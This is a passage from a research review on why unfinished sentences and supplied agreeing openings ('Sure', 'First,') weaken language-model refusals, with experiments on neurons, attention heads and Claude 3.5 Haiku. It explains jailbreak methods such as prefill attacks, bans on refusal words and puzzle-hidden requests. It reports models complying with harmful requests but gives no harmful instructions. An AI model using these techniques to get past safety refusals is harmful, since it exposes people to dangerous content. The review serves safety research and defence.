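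Baseline safety also differs between the two versions of the study. Both used 210 questions and the same judge model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate for complete questions was about 10% in 2025, compared with 32.9% without a template and 16.7% with one in 2026. The gap between the two kinds of prompt appears in both papers, but its measured size should be treated as approximate.

### What the comma does on its own

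Comparing each phrase with the comma-only version would show what the phrase adds. If a comma alone raised attack success as much as "for example", the phrase would have contributed nothing. Kim and colleagues tested the comma-only version, but in the XSTest experiment, which followed the same procedure as the main one, they counted it among the incomplete prompts and averaged it with the nine phrases. The main comparison is therefore between finished and unfinished requests, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the phrases.

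The separate rates for most phrases, and for the comma, appear only in charts, but the rate for "First," is stated for one model. When Llama ran without a template, the usual judge rated 63.3% of its replies after "First," as harmful, compared with 57.9% for incomplete prompts as a whole.

The base Llama model has the largest gap in the workshop table, even though it has no learned refusal for a phrase to weaken. This is because a base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes the same habit on harmless prompts. Base models sometimes treated a prompt as the beginning of a passage and added a short fragment, and sometimes stopped at once because the text already looked finished.

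Instruction-tuned models may also continue a question instead of answering it when they run without a chat template. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B responded to a complete harmful question by writing more of the user's request. It neither refused nor complied, but the attack success rate would count this as a failed attack. Models may therefore appear safer on complete questions partly because they sometimes don't attempt an answer. An unfinished sentence avoids this problem because continuing the text is also how the model would answer.

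The judge also recorded whether each reply contained a refusal. Comparing the phrases by refusal rate would answer the question about refusal more directly than comparing them by harmfulness score does.

### One phrase per category

The study uses only one phrase per category, so an effect could come from the category or from that particular phrase. "For example," may behave differently from "for instance" and "such as", although all three introduce examples. Supporting a claim about "Illustrative" phrases in general would require testing several of them.

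Individual words can affect refusal even without introducing a new discourse relation. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that replacing or adding a single word made small open models refuse harmful prompts less often. The effects were modest, and harmfulness rose by at most 0.04 according to one judge model. Kim and colleagues also found that refusal training on a few endings protected Llama much better after some phrases than after others, which suggests that models partly learn the phrases one by one.

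The form of the sentence matters too. "How can I descale a kettle, one way is" begins as a question and ends as a statement. Klerings and colleagues changed the form of requests while keeping their intent, without relying on unfinished sentences. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten attempts produced a harmful reply. Depending on the model, the success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the most damaging form than for a plain command.

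They then looked for a cause inside Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, and found a feature associated with commands. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can tie to a recognisable concept. When they strengthened this one, the model refused every harmful non-command it had previously answered. Refusal in this model evidently depends in part on whether a request looks like a command. If the models in Kim and colleagues' study work similarly, a phrase could weaken refusal just by making a request look less like a command.

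### When the refusal comes

Kim and colleagues also examined where refusals appear in a reply. They divide a reply into three parts,

$$Y = Y_{\text{pre}} \parallel Y_{\text{term}} \parallel Y_{\text{post}}$$

where $Y_{\text{term}}$ is the token that completes the unfinished sentence, and the other parts are whatever comes before and after it. They expected harmful content mostly in the first part and refusals mostly in the last, and this is what they found. Anthropic's researchers saw a similar delay in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which began a harmful answer and refused once it reached a new sentence.

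The workshop table shows how common late refusals can be. After "one way is", 30% of Gemma-3-4B's replies were harmful, and 26% of all its replies were harmful but followed by a refusal. The corresponding figures were 42% and 30% for Qwen3-4B, and 67% but only 26% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base Llama model almost never refused afterwards, as one would expect.

These late refusals fit the grammatical explanation, in which the connecting phrase only delays the refusal until the sentence is complete, much better than the idea that the phrase makes the model treat the request as acceptable. If the model treated the request as acceptable, it would be unlikely to refuse one sentence later. The late refusals also limit what can be concluded from a harmfulness score, because a reply with one harmful sentence followed by a refusal is a different failure from a full set of instructions.

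However, some of the pattern follows from grammar alone. A refusal is normally a sentence, and a new sentence can't properly begin right after "one way is to". A model can still finish the sentence with something harmless, or break off and refuse. In Kim and colleagues' own results, Gemma-3-4B wrote nothing harmful in about 70% of its replies after "one way is". This contradicts their claim in the workshop version that harmful content is "inevitable" at this point if the model follows its training data. They reasoned that the model has to stay consistent with the latest words.

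The measure of delay, "refusal distance", has a related weakness. It is the number of tokens before the refusal begins, and it is defined as if all of those tokens were harmful. A model that completed the sentence harmlessly and then refused would still have a long refusal distance.

The researchers also added an instruction to keep writing for as long as possible without finishing the sentence. Refusals then came later. In the workshop version, harmful replies rose from about 30% to 50%, while replies that only refused fell from 45% to 27%. The instruction doesn't mention harmful content, so this result supports the link between sentence endings and refusals. But the instruction also tells the model to elaborate endlessly, which may itself make a model that follows instructions more likely to comply. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of sentence grammar from the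 effect of being told to be thorough.

### Steering the neurons that end sentences

If a model refuses late because its sentence is unfinished, making it end the sentence sooner should bring the refusal forward. Kim and colleagues tested this inside two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They looked for individual neurons, the small units that process each token, whose activity rises where a sentence ends. A neuron counted as a "termination neuron" if

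$$\text{Corr}\left(h_{l,n}(t),\ \mathbb{1}[y_t \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{term}}]\right) \geq 0.25$$

Here $h_{l,n}(t)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ at position $t$, and the indicator is 1 where the token is a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. The researchers then steered the model by multiplying these neurons' activity by a factor $\alpha$ of 0.25, 2 or 4 as it generated text.

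Raising the factor from 0.25 to 2 produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful replies, as the grammatical explanation predicts. At 4, refusals became less common again and the models wrote unrelated text, so the range of useful factors is narrow.

The successful result is harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons. Steering almost any part of a model can turn a borderline reply into a refusal. When Klerings and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen features, about 18% of harmful replies became refusals, compared with 100% for the feature tied to commands. Without a similar comparison, one can't tell how much of the effect Kim and colleagues found depends on the ability to end a sentence.

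They also searched for "continuation neurons", a name that refers to continued text and has nothing to do with the discourse relation called Continuation. To find them, they ran the model under two instructions. One told it to stop as soon as it detected a harmful request, and the other told it to write on without concluding. They collected the neurons that were active near sentence endings under each instruction, and removed from the second set any that were also in the first:

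$$N_{\text{Diff}} = N_{\text{write on}} \setminus N_{\text{stop}}$$

Strengthening the remaining neurons made harmful replies more common, but strengthening the neurons found only under the instruction to stop increased refusals only slightly.

A sample in the workshop version casts some doubt on whether the two sets of neurons have opposite effects. As the factor rose from 0.25 to 4, the model's first sentence grew from 25 to 66 characters with one set and from 25 to 69 with the other, and in both cases its content went from harmless to harmful. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that the size of the factor may matter as much as the choice of neurons.

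Steering the continuation neurons also had side effects, which the researchers measured on XSTest. When they reduced the neurons' activity to a quarter, the model refused more harmful prompts and still answered nearly as many harmless ones. When they doubled or quadrupled the activity, the model refused fewer harmful prompts and answered more harmless ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that these neurons suppress refusal broadly, which would make them less specific to unfinished sentences than their name implies.

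The models mostly kept their general ability. At the highest factor, Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 42.8% to 35.5%, but its scores on two other tests changed little. Gemma-3-4B's scores hardly changed, but MMLU could not have shown much damage because the model scored only 24.2% without steering, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

The researchers had hoped to make a model refuse abruptly, in the middle of a harmful sentence, but they acknowledged in the workshop version that none of their interventions did this.

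### Chat templates and GPT-4o

Adding a chat template is another way to test the grammatical explanation. If the explanation is right, the template should narrow the gap between complete and incomplete questions, because the model starts a new turn instead of continuing the user's sentence. A new turn can naturally begin with "I can't help with that" even if the user's sentence was unfinished.

It did in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it almost vanished, but in Qwen3-4B it grew from about 8 percentage points to 23. The unfinished sentence therefore seems to have been harmful in Llama mainly because it made the model continue raw text. This doesn't explain the result in Qwen, whose refusal training may have included few messages that break off, or which may treat the phrase as a request for a particular kind of answer. Kim and colleagues give these rates only for incomplete prompts as a group,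 so it's unclear whether the phrases ranked the same with the template.

The template also raised Qwen's rate for complete questions. This would make sense if Qwen often continued the question instead of answering it when there was no template. A template signals that an answer should come next, and some of the answers are harmful.

Kim and colleagues also tried the nine phrases on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Average harmfulness was low on the scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.052 to 0.095 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.017 to 0.041 for GPT-4o, depending on the phrase. A low average can include a few seriously harmful replies, but GPT-4o's non-zero scores were also mostly low. The researchers give no scores for complete questions for comparison, so these results don't establish that the phrases made either model less safe. They could not test Claude and other GPT models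 properly because safety restrictions in the companies' interfaces cut many replies short.

The phrases also ranked differently in the two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest after "One way is", and the three phrases that stop mid-phrase averaged 0.085, compared with 0.061 for the other six. In GPT-4o the two averages were nearly equal, at 0.031 and 0.033. GPT-4o scored highest after "For example," and lowest after "Step 1:", which was one of the two strongest phrases in the open models.

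## An agreeing phrase moved from the request into the reply

Kim and colleagues kept their connecting phrases inside the user's message, even when they used a chat template. Deng and colleagues put a phrase there too, and then moved it into the reply. In a harmless version of their prompt, a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the question is followed by a phrase that accepts the request, promises a step-by-step guide and breaks off after "First,". In the "clean" prompt, the marker that ends the user's turn comes after this phrase, so the model starts a fresh reply. In the "jailbreak" prompt, the marker comes before the phrase, so the model has to continue from "First," as though it had written the phrase itself.

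The two models were Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024). Both typically refused the clean prompts. With the jailbreak prompts, GPT-4 rated 16% of LLaMA-2's replies as harmful on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. It rated 26% as harmful on JailbreakBench and 58% on MaliciousInstruct, which have 100 instructions each. Qwen's rates were 36% on JailbreakBench and 68% on MaliciousInstruct. The rise from the clean prompts is large, but its exact size is unclear because Deng and colleagues plot the clean-prompt rates without stating them.

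As in Kim and colleagues' tests, the unfinished sentence didn't force a model to write something harmful, and LLaMA-2 resisted 84% of the AdvBench prompts. Deng and colleagues print six replies that the unmodified models gave to jailbreak prompts. Three are plain refusals, and the other three begin by completing the sentence with a warning, such as "it's important to note that".

One of these warnings, from Qwen, continues with a note that the information is for educational purposes only, which sounds like the start of an answer, but the 32-token limit cut off the rest. Deng and colleagues reasoned that a reply usually shows early on whether the model will refuse. But the limit can hide late compliance as well as late refusals, so these attack success rates describe only the first sentence or so of each reply.

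### What else changes when the phrase moves

Moving the phrase into the reply changes both the speaker and the phrase's relation to the request, since "Sure" accepts the request only when it appears in the model's own turn. This experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The move also puts the agreeing phrase between the marker that opens the model's turn and the first word the model writes in the jailbreak prompt, whereas with the clean prompt the model starts writing right after that marker. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity at such markers distinguishes harmful text from harmless text much better than its activity at the words it has just generated.

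The phrase also combines an agreement with a connecting phrase. "Sure," and "First," are separate items in Kim and colleagues' list of nine. Testing each alone, in both the request and the reply, would show whether the agreement matters or whether an unfinished list is enough.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ran some of the missing controls on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller relative of Deng and colleagues' Qwen model. A short agreeing opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The model also refused at most 7% of the same requests after harmless openings, such as "Here's a fun fact:" or one that agreed to write a poem. But none of the replies after the poem opening contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% after the first opening. So a model can fail to refuse without having agreed to anything, and agreeing is not enough to make it write something harmful,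 because what it writes depends heavily on what the opening announces.

Kwon then blocked the model from attending to the supplied opening while it wrote the first few words of its reply. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and harmful content fell from 51% of replies to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt changed almost nothing. In the base version of the model, the same block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. Since the base model has no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, most of the opening's influence must come from ordinary text prediction. Kwon also found a smaller effect specific to refusal. With the opening blocked, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

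A model might also notice that it did not write the words. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless either-or questions on which a model had a stable preference. They inserted text arguing for the other option, then asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the kind, and never disowned its own words. When the inserted text opened its reply, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but still went along with it in 28% of trials. Recognising that someone else wrote an opening is evidently not enough to make a model abandon it, at least on a trivial question.

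When Opus 4.5 did abandon an inserted opening, it could do so with a contrast. In one example, the opening praised blockbuster games, but the model continued with "That said" and chose indie games.

### Finding the attention heads involved

Deng and colleagues searched their two models for the attention heads that make them respond differently to clean and jailbreak prompts. They used path patching, which is related to the activation patching that Miao and Kan used on connectives. Path patching copies one head's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on the other and measures how much the model's next-token prediction changes.

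The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token the model could write next. If $P_{\text{cl}}$ is the prediction after the clean prompt, $P_*$ the prediction after the jailbreak prompt and $P_{\text{pt}}$ the prediction after patching, the score of a head is

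$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{cl}} \parallel P_*) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{cl}} \parallel P_{\text{pt}})$$

Deng and colleagues read a large score as a sign that the head brings the model back towards its clean behaviour. This doesn't fit the procedure they describe, which copies activity from the jailbreak run into the clean run. A head with no influence would leave the clean prediction untouched, making the second term zero and giving that head the highest score. The formula works if the copying goes from the clean run into the jailbreak run, because a head with no influence scores zero. They report small scores for most heads and large ones for a few, mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27 of LLaMA-2, so they probably described the direction of copying wrongly.

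A high score shows that a head matters, but not whether it makes the model more or less likely to comply. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring heads and set the activity of each to zero while the model answered jailbreak prompts. They called a head a "safety head" if attack success rose, since removing it had weakened the model's resistance, and a "continuation head" if attack success fell. "Continuation" here refers to continuing text, as it does in Kim and colleagues' "continuation neurons".

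They also multiplied the heads' activity by a factor $w$, where 1 leaves a head unchanged. The table gives attack success rates against LLaMA-2 with three heads of one type zeroed or amplified fivefold.

| Test set | Unchanged | Safety heads zeroed | Safety heads ×5 | Continuation heads zeroed | Continuation heads ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 4.4% | 11.2% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 63.0% |
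| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 92.0% |

The zeroing results are partly true by definition, because the researchers used the same test to sort the heads. But zeroing three random heads changed attack success by at most one percentage point, so the chosen heads are clearly unusual. The effect of amplifying the heads was a separate prediction, and it held on all three sets.

The size of the amplified effects is harder to interpret, because five times the normal activity is far outside the range of ordinary use and Deng and colleagues don't report amplifying random heads for comparison. Zeroing the three continuation heads has a more modest effect. Going by the overall rates, more than two thirds of the successful attacks on each set would still have succeeded without those heads, so most of the phrase's effect must depend on other parts of the model.

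The function of the continuation heads is also unclear. They could carry a general tendency to extend text, or they could respond to the word "Sure" or to the beginning of a list. Measuring them on harmless text with different openings would help decide between these explanations. The existence of safety heads is less surprising, since *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) had already found that refusals depend on a small number of heads.

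### Recognising harm and refusing to help

A safety head could help a model detect that a request is harmful, or it could help the model decline after detecting the harm. To distinguish these possibilities, Deng and colleagues asked the models whether each request was illegal or harmful and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The correct answer for a harmful request is "Yes", so a general tendency to refuse would, if anything, produce the wrong answer.

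LLaMA-2 identified 89.0% of the AdvBench instructions as harmful. Zeroing a safety head lowered this to 51.5%, and amplifying it fivefold raised it to 96.2%. Deng and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-2's safety heads mainly recognise harm. In Qwen, the figure stayed at 97.1% after zeroing but fell to 44.6% with fivefold amplification. They conclude that Qwen's safety heads mainly produce refusals, and that amplifying them made the model say "No" when it should have said "Yes".

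The best evidence here is that Qwen recognised harm equally well without its safety heads. The drop under amplification could just mean the model had stopped working properly. LLaMA-2's lower accuracy on harmful requests after zeroing could also come from a general push towards "No". Results on harmless requests can't show whether this happened, because LLaMA-2 already answered "No" to 99.8% of them.

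Qwen's heads may not be specific to harm either. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions that a model can't answer, such as questions about things that don't exist. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two kinds of refusal shifted the model's activity at the end of the prompt in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.79, where 1 means the same direction). The grounds for refusing became distinct mainly in later layers. If Deng and colleagues' heads belong to the part of the process that both kinds of refusal share, amplifying them should also make Qwen decline harmless questions that it can't answer.

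The agreeing opening doesn't hide the harm from the model. It comes after the request, and a model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the opening can't change what the model computed at the request. Kwon trained a simple classifier to predict harmfulness from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The requests that the model went on to comply with scored 0.975 out of 1 on average, about the same as harmful requests in general. With a weaker opening, which the model resisted in 41 of 70 cases, it was somewhat more likely to refuse when the harm score was higher. That fits Deng and colleagues' finding that LLaMA-2 resists better when they amplify attention heads that seem to recognise harm.

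### Head Competition Steering

Deng and colleagues built a defence from the two kinds of heads, which they call Head Competition Steering (HCS). For every token, the model runs three times: once unchanged, once with its safety heads amplified, and once with its continuation heads amplified. Each run yields a raw score, $z$, for every possible next token. The defence combines them as

$$z_{\text{HCS}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha \, (z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}})$$

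and picks the token with the highest result. Tokens gain if the safety heads favour them and lose if the continuation heads do, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Because three runs per token are slow, the researchers also trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered version in a single run.

The table gives attack success rates on the two smaller sets, where lower is better, and two ability scores, where higher is better. MMLU is the broad multiple-choice exam that Kim and colleagues also used, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

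| Version | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, unchanged | 26% | 58% | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA-2, steered with random heads | 24% | 53% | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| LLaMA-2, HCS | 11% | 10% | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| LLaMA-2, trained to imitate HCS | 9% | 12% | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5, unchanged | 36% | 68% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5, steered with random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0 | 65.1 |
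| Qwen2.5, HCS | 9% | 7% | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5, trained to imitate HCS | 8% | 5% | 74.1 | 71.9 |

Unlike Kim and colleagues' neuron steering, this experiment included a comparison with random components. Steering with random heads gave little protection, so the effect depends on which heads the researchers chose. Steering with the chosen heads lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 10.9 points, but random heads lowered it by 7.4, so most of the damage seems to come from the method rather than from these particular heads. The imitating copies showed almost none of this damage. Ordinary safety fine-tuning also lowered attack success, but left Qwen's IFEval score at 59.2.

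These figures are probably a little too favourable. Deng and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by its results on the same two sets that supply the final scores, and they tested the defence against the same attack they had used to find the heads. The experiment doesn't show that the defence would work against a different opening.

### Refusal training and the first few tokens

A few words at the start of a reply have such influence partly because refusal training mostly affects that part of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For a Gemma model, 96.7% began with "I am unable". The researchers also ran chat models and their base versions over the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions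 at each token. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ shows why such training can look successful:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by making the first token, $h_1$, very unlikely. Given that token, the remaining tokens can stay as likely as they were in the base model. Anyone who supplies the start of the answer then bypasses the only part that training changed. In LLaMA-2, attacks that supplied five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 42.1% of the time, and supplying 40 raised the rate only to 57.0%.

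Starting the reply with an apology has the opposite effect. LLaMA-2's base version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 14.4% when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize", and to 2.1% when they started it with "I apologize, but I cannot". The further drop probably comes from the refusal in the longer opening, "I cannot", rather than from the contrast signaled by "but".

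Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would concentrate on the start. Once a refusal has begun, a base model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens give training little to correct. In their idealised version, the base model assigns the right next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$ after some point in the reply. The gradient, which determines how far training can move the prediction, is then smaller than

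$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the possible change. Real models are far less certain than this. In the two Llama base models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off at roughly 0.5, for refusals and harmful answers alike. The proof therefore describes a tendency that real models share to some degree. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so training adjusts them more strongly.

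This evidence supports only a minimal version of the commitment explanation. A model continues whatever the reply has begun, whether that is a refusal, a harmful answer or a poem, and it need not represent "Sure" as a promise to do so.

### Training a model to refuse in mid-sentence

Qi and colleagues tried to fix the problem with training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. A harmless imitation is "Step 1: Fill the kettle with I can't help with that." The examples have no "however", and often no full stop, where the answer turns into a refusal. As they acknowledge, nobody writes like this, so ordinary training data contain nothing similar.

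They trained the model to make a refusal $r$ likely after the request $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply $h$, that is, to raise $P(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$. Half the time $k$ was 0, so the refusal came right after the request, and otherwise $k$ was chosen at random from 1 to 100. They used 256 such examples, mixed with harmless requests so that the model would keep answering those normally.

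Training reduced the success rate of attacks on LLaMA-2 from 42.1% to 2.8% when the attacker supplied the first five tokens of the reply, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when the attacker supplied the first 40. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The supplied beginnings were all shorter than the longest ones in training, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle much longer ones.

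This result is important for the grammatical explanation. Kim and colleagues tried to make a model refuse in the middle of a harmful sentence by steering its neurons, but failed. Qi and colleagues came close to this with a small amount of training. Training can therefore override a model's tendency to finish a sentence before refusing, and the model doesn't need a connective to switch from complying to refusing. Adding "However," where the training examples switch to refusal would show whether a connective makes the behavior easier to learn or makes it depend on that word.

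Later methods also target text deeper in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did at tokens 20 to 100. The usual assumption still seems to be that refusal training is shallow. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes current models this way, though it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim.

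### How newer models word their refusals

The stock phrases that Qi and colleagues counted have become less common. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the replies using ideas from research on how people refuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in 0–4% by early 2026.

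Refusals have remained direct. Across the 16 models, 90% of refusals were explicit, meaning they contained words that plainly decline the action. Only 3% had an "explanatory preface", a specific comment on the request before the refusal. The 3% figure is better evidence of where refusals start, because an explicit refusal could come at the end of a reply.

It is also the less reliable one. GPT-5.5 did the classifying, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators on prefaces, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.5 no better than chance. This may be weak evidence about either judge, since the human annotators had found just two prefaces in 77 refusals. Prefaces are rare by any of these counts, so a model's first few words probably still settle most refusals, even though the words have changed.

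Connectives seem more likely to appear after the refusal than before it. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it gave some safer help. "But" and "instead" are natural ways to introduce such an offer, although Li, Wang and colleagues did not count these words.

### Supplied openings in larger and newer models

Deng and colleagues' models are small and very old by late-2026 standards, but agreeing openings also work on somewhat larger ones. Kwon found that an agreeing opening cut refusals from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. According to *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), large recent open-weight models are still susceptible to supplied openings, and greater size generally doesn't protect them. None of this work repeats Deng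 and colleagues' comparison of one phrase in two positions, and nobody has looked for the same two kinds of heads in a leading model.

Companies that host their own models can forbid users from supplying the start of a reply. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, some Claude models return an error if a request ends with a partly written reply. A release note from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), identifies these as Claude 4.6 and later.

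### Asking for agreement and forbidding refusal words

A user who can't write the start of a model's reply can still ask the model to open with a given phrase. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 32 harmful prompts. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to one prompt without any attack, seven when asked to open with an agreeing phrase, and two when asked to open with "Hello!". Claude v1.3 answered none in any condition.

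The difference between seven and two suggests that the content of the opening matters, though with so few prompts it could partly be luck. GPT-4 could still refuse after "Hello!", while Kwon's model rarely refused after "Here's a fun fact:". This might be because "Hello!" is a complete sentence and the other opening is not, but the models and methods differ too much to be sure.

Wei and colleagues also told the models to answer without the usual language of refusal. GPT-4 then answered eight of the 32 prompts and Claude v1.3 answered five. When the researchers reversed the rules, for example by inviting the model to consider apologising, neither model answered any of the prompts.

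Wei and colleagues' list of forbidden words includes "however" and "instead", both of which can introduce a contrast. Banning "however" could plausibly matter, because the word gives a model that has started to comply an easy way to switch to refusing. But the list also bans words that state a refusal directly, such as "cannot" and "unable", and other rules exclude apologies and disclaimers. Wei and colleagues tested the rules only together. To isolate the effect of the contrast words, one would have to forbid "however" while allowing "I cannot", and then see whether the model still switched to refusing.

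## Claude 3.5 Haiku: answering first, then saying "However"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a reply in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a harmful request, finished its sentence, wrote "However" and refused. In one test, the Anthropic researchers switched off some of the activity inside the model that led to "However", and the model still refused but didn't write the word. It is hard to prevent the word through instructions alone without also changing something else.

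Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Researchers gave it a word puzzle whose answer was the name of a weapon, asked how to make one, and told it to answer at once, without reasoning step by step. Haiku wrote the hidden word and a sentence of general information about making the weapon. It then began its next sentence with "However" and declined to give details. When the researchers asked for the same instructions directly, Haiku refused from the start.

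### Features and attribution graphs

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. They labelled each feature by reading the texts on which it was most active. Some features were active on text about making the weapon, and some on harmful requests of many kinds. Others, which they called "new sentence" features, were active on full stops.

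An attribution graph shows how the active features led to one word of the reply. Its nodes are the tokens so far, the active features and the word to be explained. An edge between two nodes shows how much the first directly raised or lowered the second. The researchers removed the weak nodes and edges, then grouped features with similar labels by hand. The graph also has "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for the part of Haiku's activity that the imitation failed to reproduce.

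The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed a group of features in Haiku itself and checked whether the reply changed as the graph predicted.

In the graph for the direct request, features for the weapon and the word "make" together activate features for making the weapon. These activate the harmful-request features, which promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connected them to the general harmful-request features. If so, Haiku refuses only once it has connected a request to one of those harms.

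### How the puzzle delayed the refusal

Separate features in Haiku each promoted some of the letters in the puzzle's answer, and only their combined effect on the output produced the whole word. The result was misspelled about 10% of the time. The graph suggests that Haiku never put the word together internally before writing it. The model therefore had nothing harmful to detect until the word was in the reply.

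Even then, Haiku did not refuse. The researchers found two plausible harmful-request features at that point, but they were only about 30% and 10% as active as on the direct request. They attribute this to Haiku not yet having combined the weapon's name, which was in its reply, with the request for instructions, which was in the user's message. Haiku combined them when it began its answer by restating the request. The features for making the weapon then rose to about 80% of their level on the direct request.

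To test this, the researchers activated one of those features earlier, as soon as Haiku had written the hidden word. The harmful-request features became active, and Haiku could refuse immediately. Features that respond more generally to the weapon's name had much less effect, raising the chance of refusal to 6% at most. The researchers had to make the first feature ten times as active as it later became by itself, which is well outside its normal range. But the comparison supports their view that recognising the weapon was not enough to make Haiku refuse.

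This is an example of what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. Haiku could follow the puzzle well enough to begin an answer, but the features that normally lead to a refusal became active only after the answer had started.

### The chance of refusing within the sentence

By the time Haiku had restated the request, it had the information it needed to refuse. Lindsey and colleagues examined the likely next words at each later position to see where a refusal could still begin.

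| Point in the reply | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|
| After the hidden word | Negligible |
| After the phrase restating the request | About 5% |
| After the first verb of the instructions | About 30% |
| After the first named material | Very low until the clause or sentence ended |
| At the start of the next sentence | Haiku wrote "However" and refused |

The two percentages measure slightly different things. The 5% is the chance that Haiku's next word was "I" and it went on to refuse. The 30% is the share of completions in which Haiku referred vaguely to certain materials and added, in the same sentence, that it would not give specifics.

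These mid-sentence refusals bear on the grammatical explanation because they show that Haiku could refuse before the end of a sentence, as long as the refusal fit the words already there. "Certain materials" can easily be followed by a clause that declines to name them, but once Haiku had named one material, the natural continuation was to name another.

The chance of refusal fell after the reply named the first material, even though the reply had just become more harmful. This also counts against a simpler explanation, that a model becomes more likely to refuse as harmful text builds up, because the chance of refusal would then have kept rising through the sentence.

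There is similar evidence from other models. Kim and colleagues found that refusals of incomplete prompts mostly came after the sentence had ended. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) reports that in text added to harmful requests, small open models' measured margin for refusal can shrink within a sentence and widen again when it ends.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to leave out punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, as one would expect if Haiku needs a sentence boundary to switch to refusing. However, the instruction also makes the whole reply unusual, so the missing full stop may not be the only reason.

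The exact percentages probably generalize poorly to other prompts. When the researchers changed one word of the puzzle without changing its answer, Haiku's probability of refusing was high at the point where it had been 5% with the original prompt.

### Switching off the "new sentence" features

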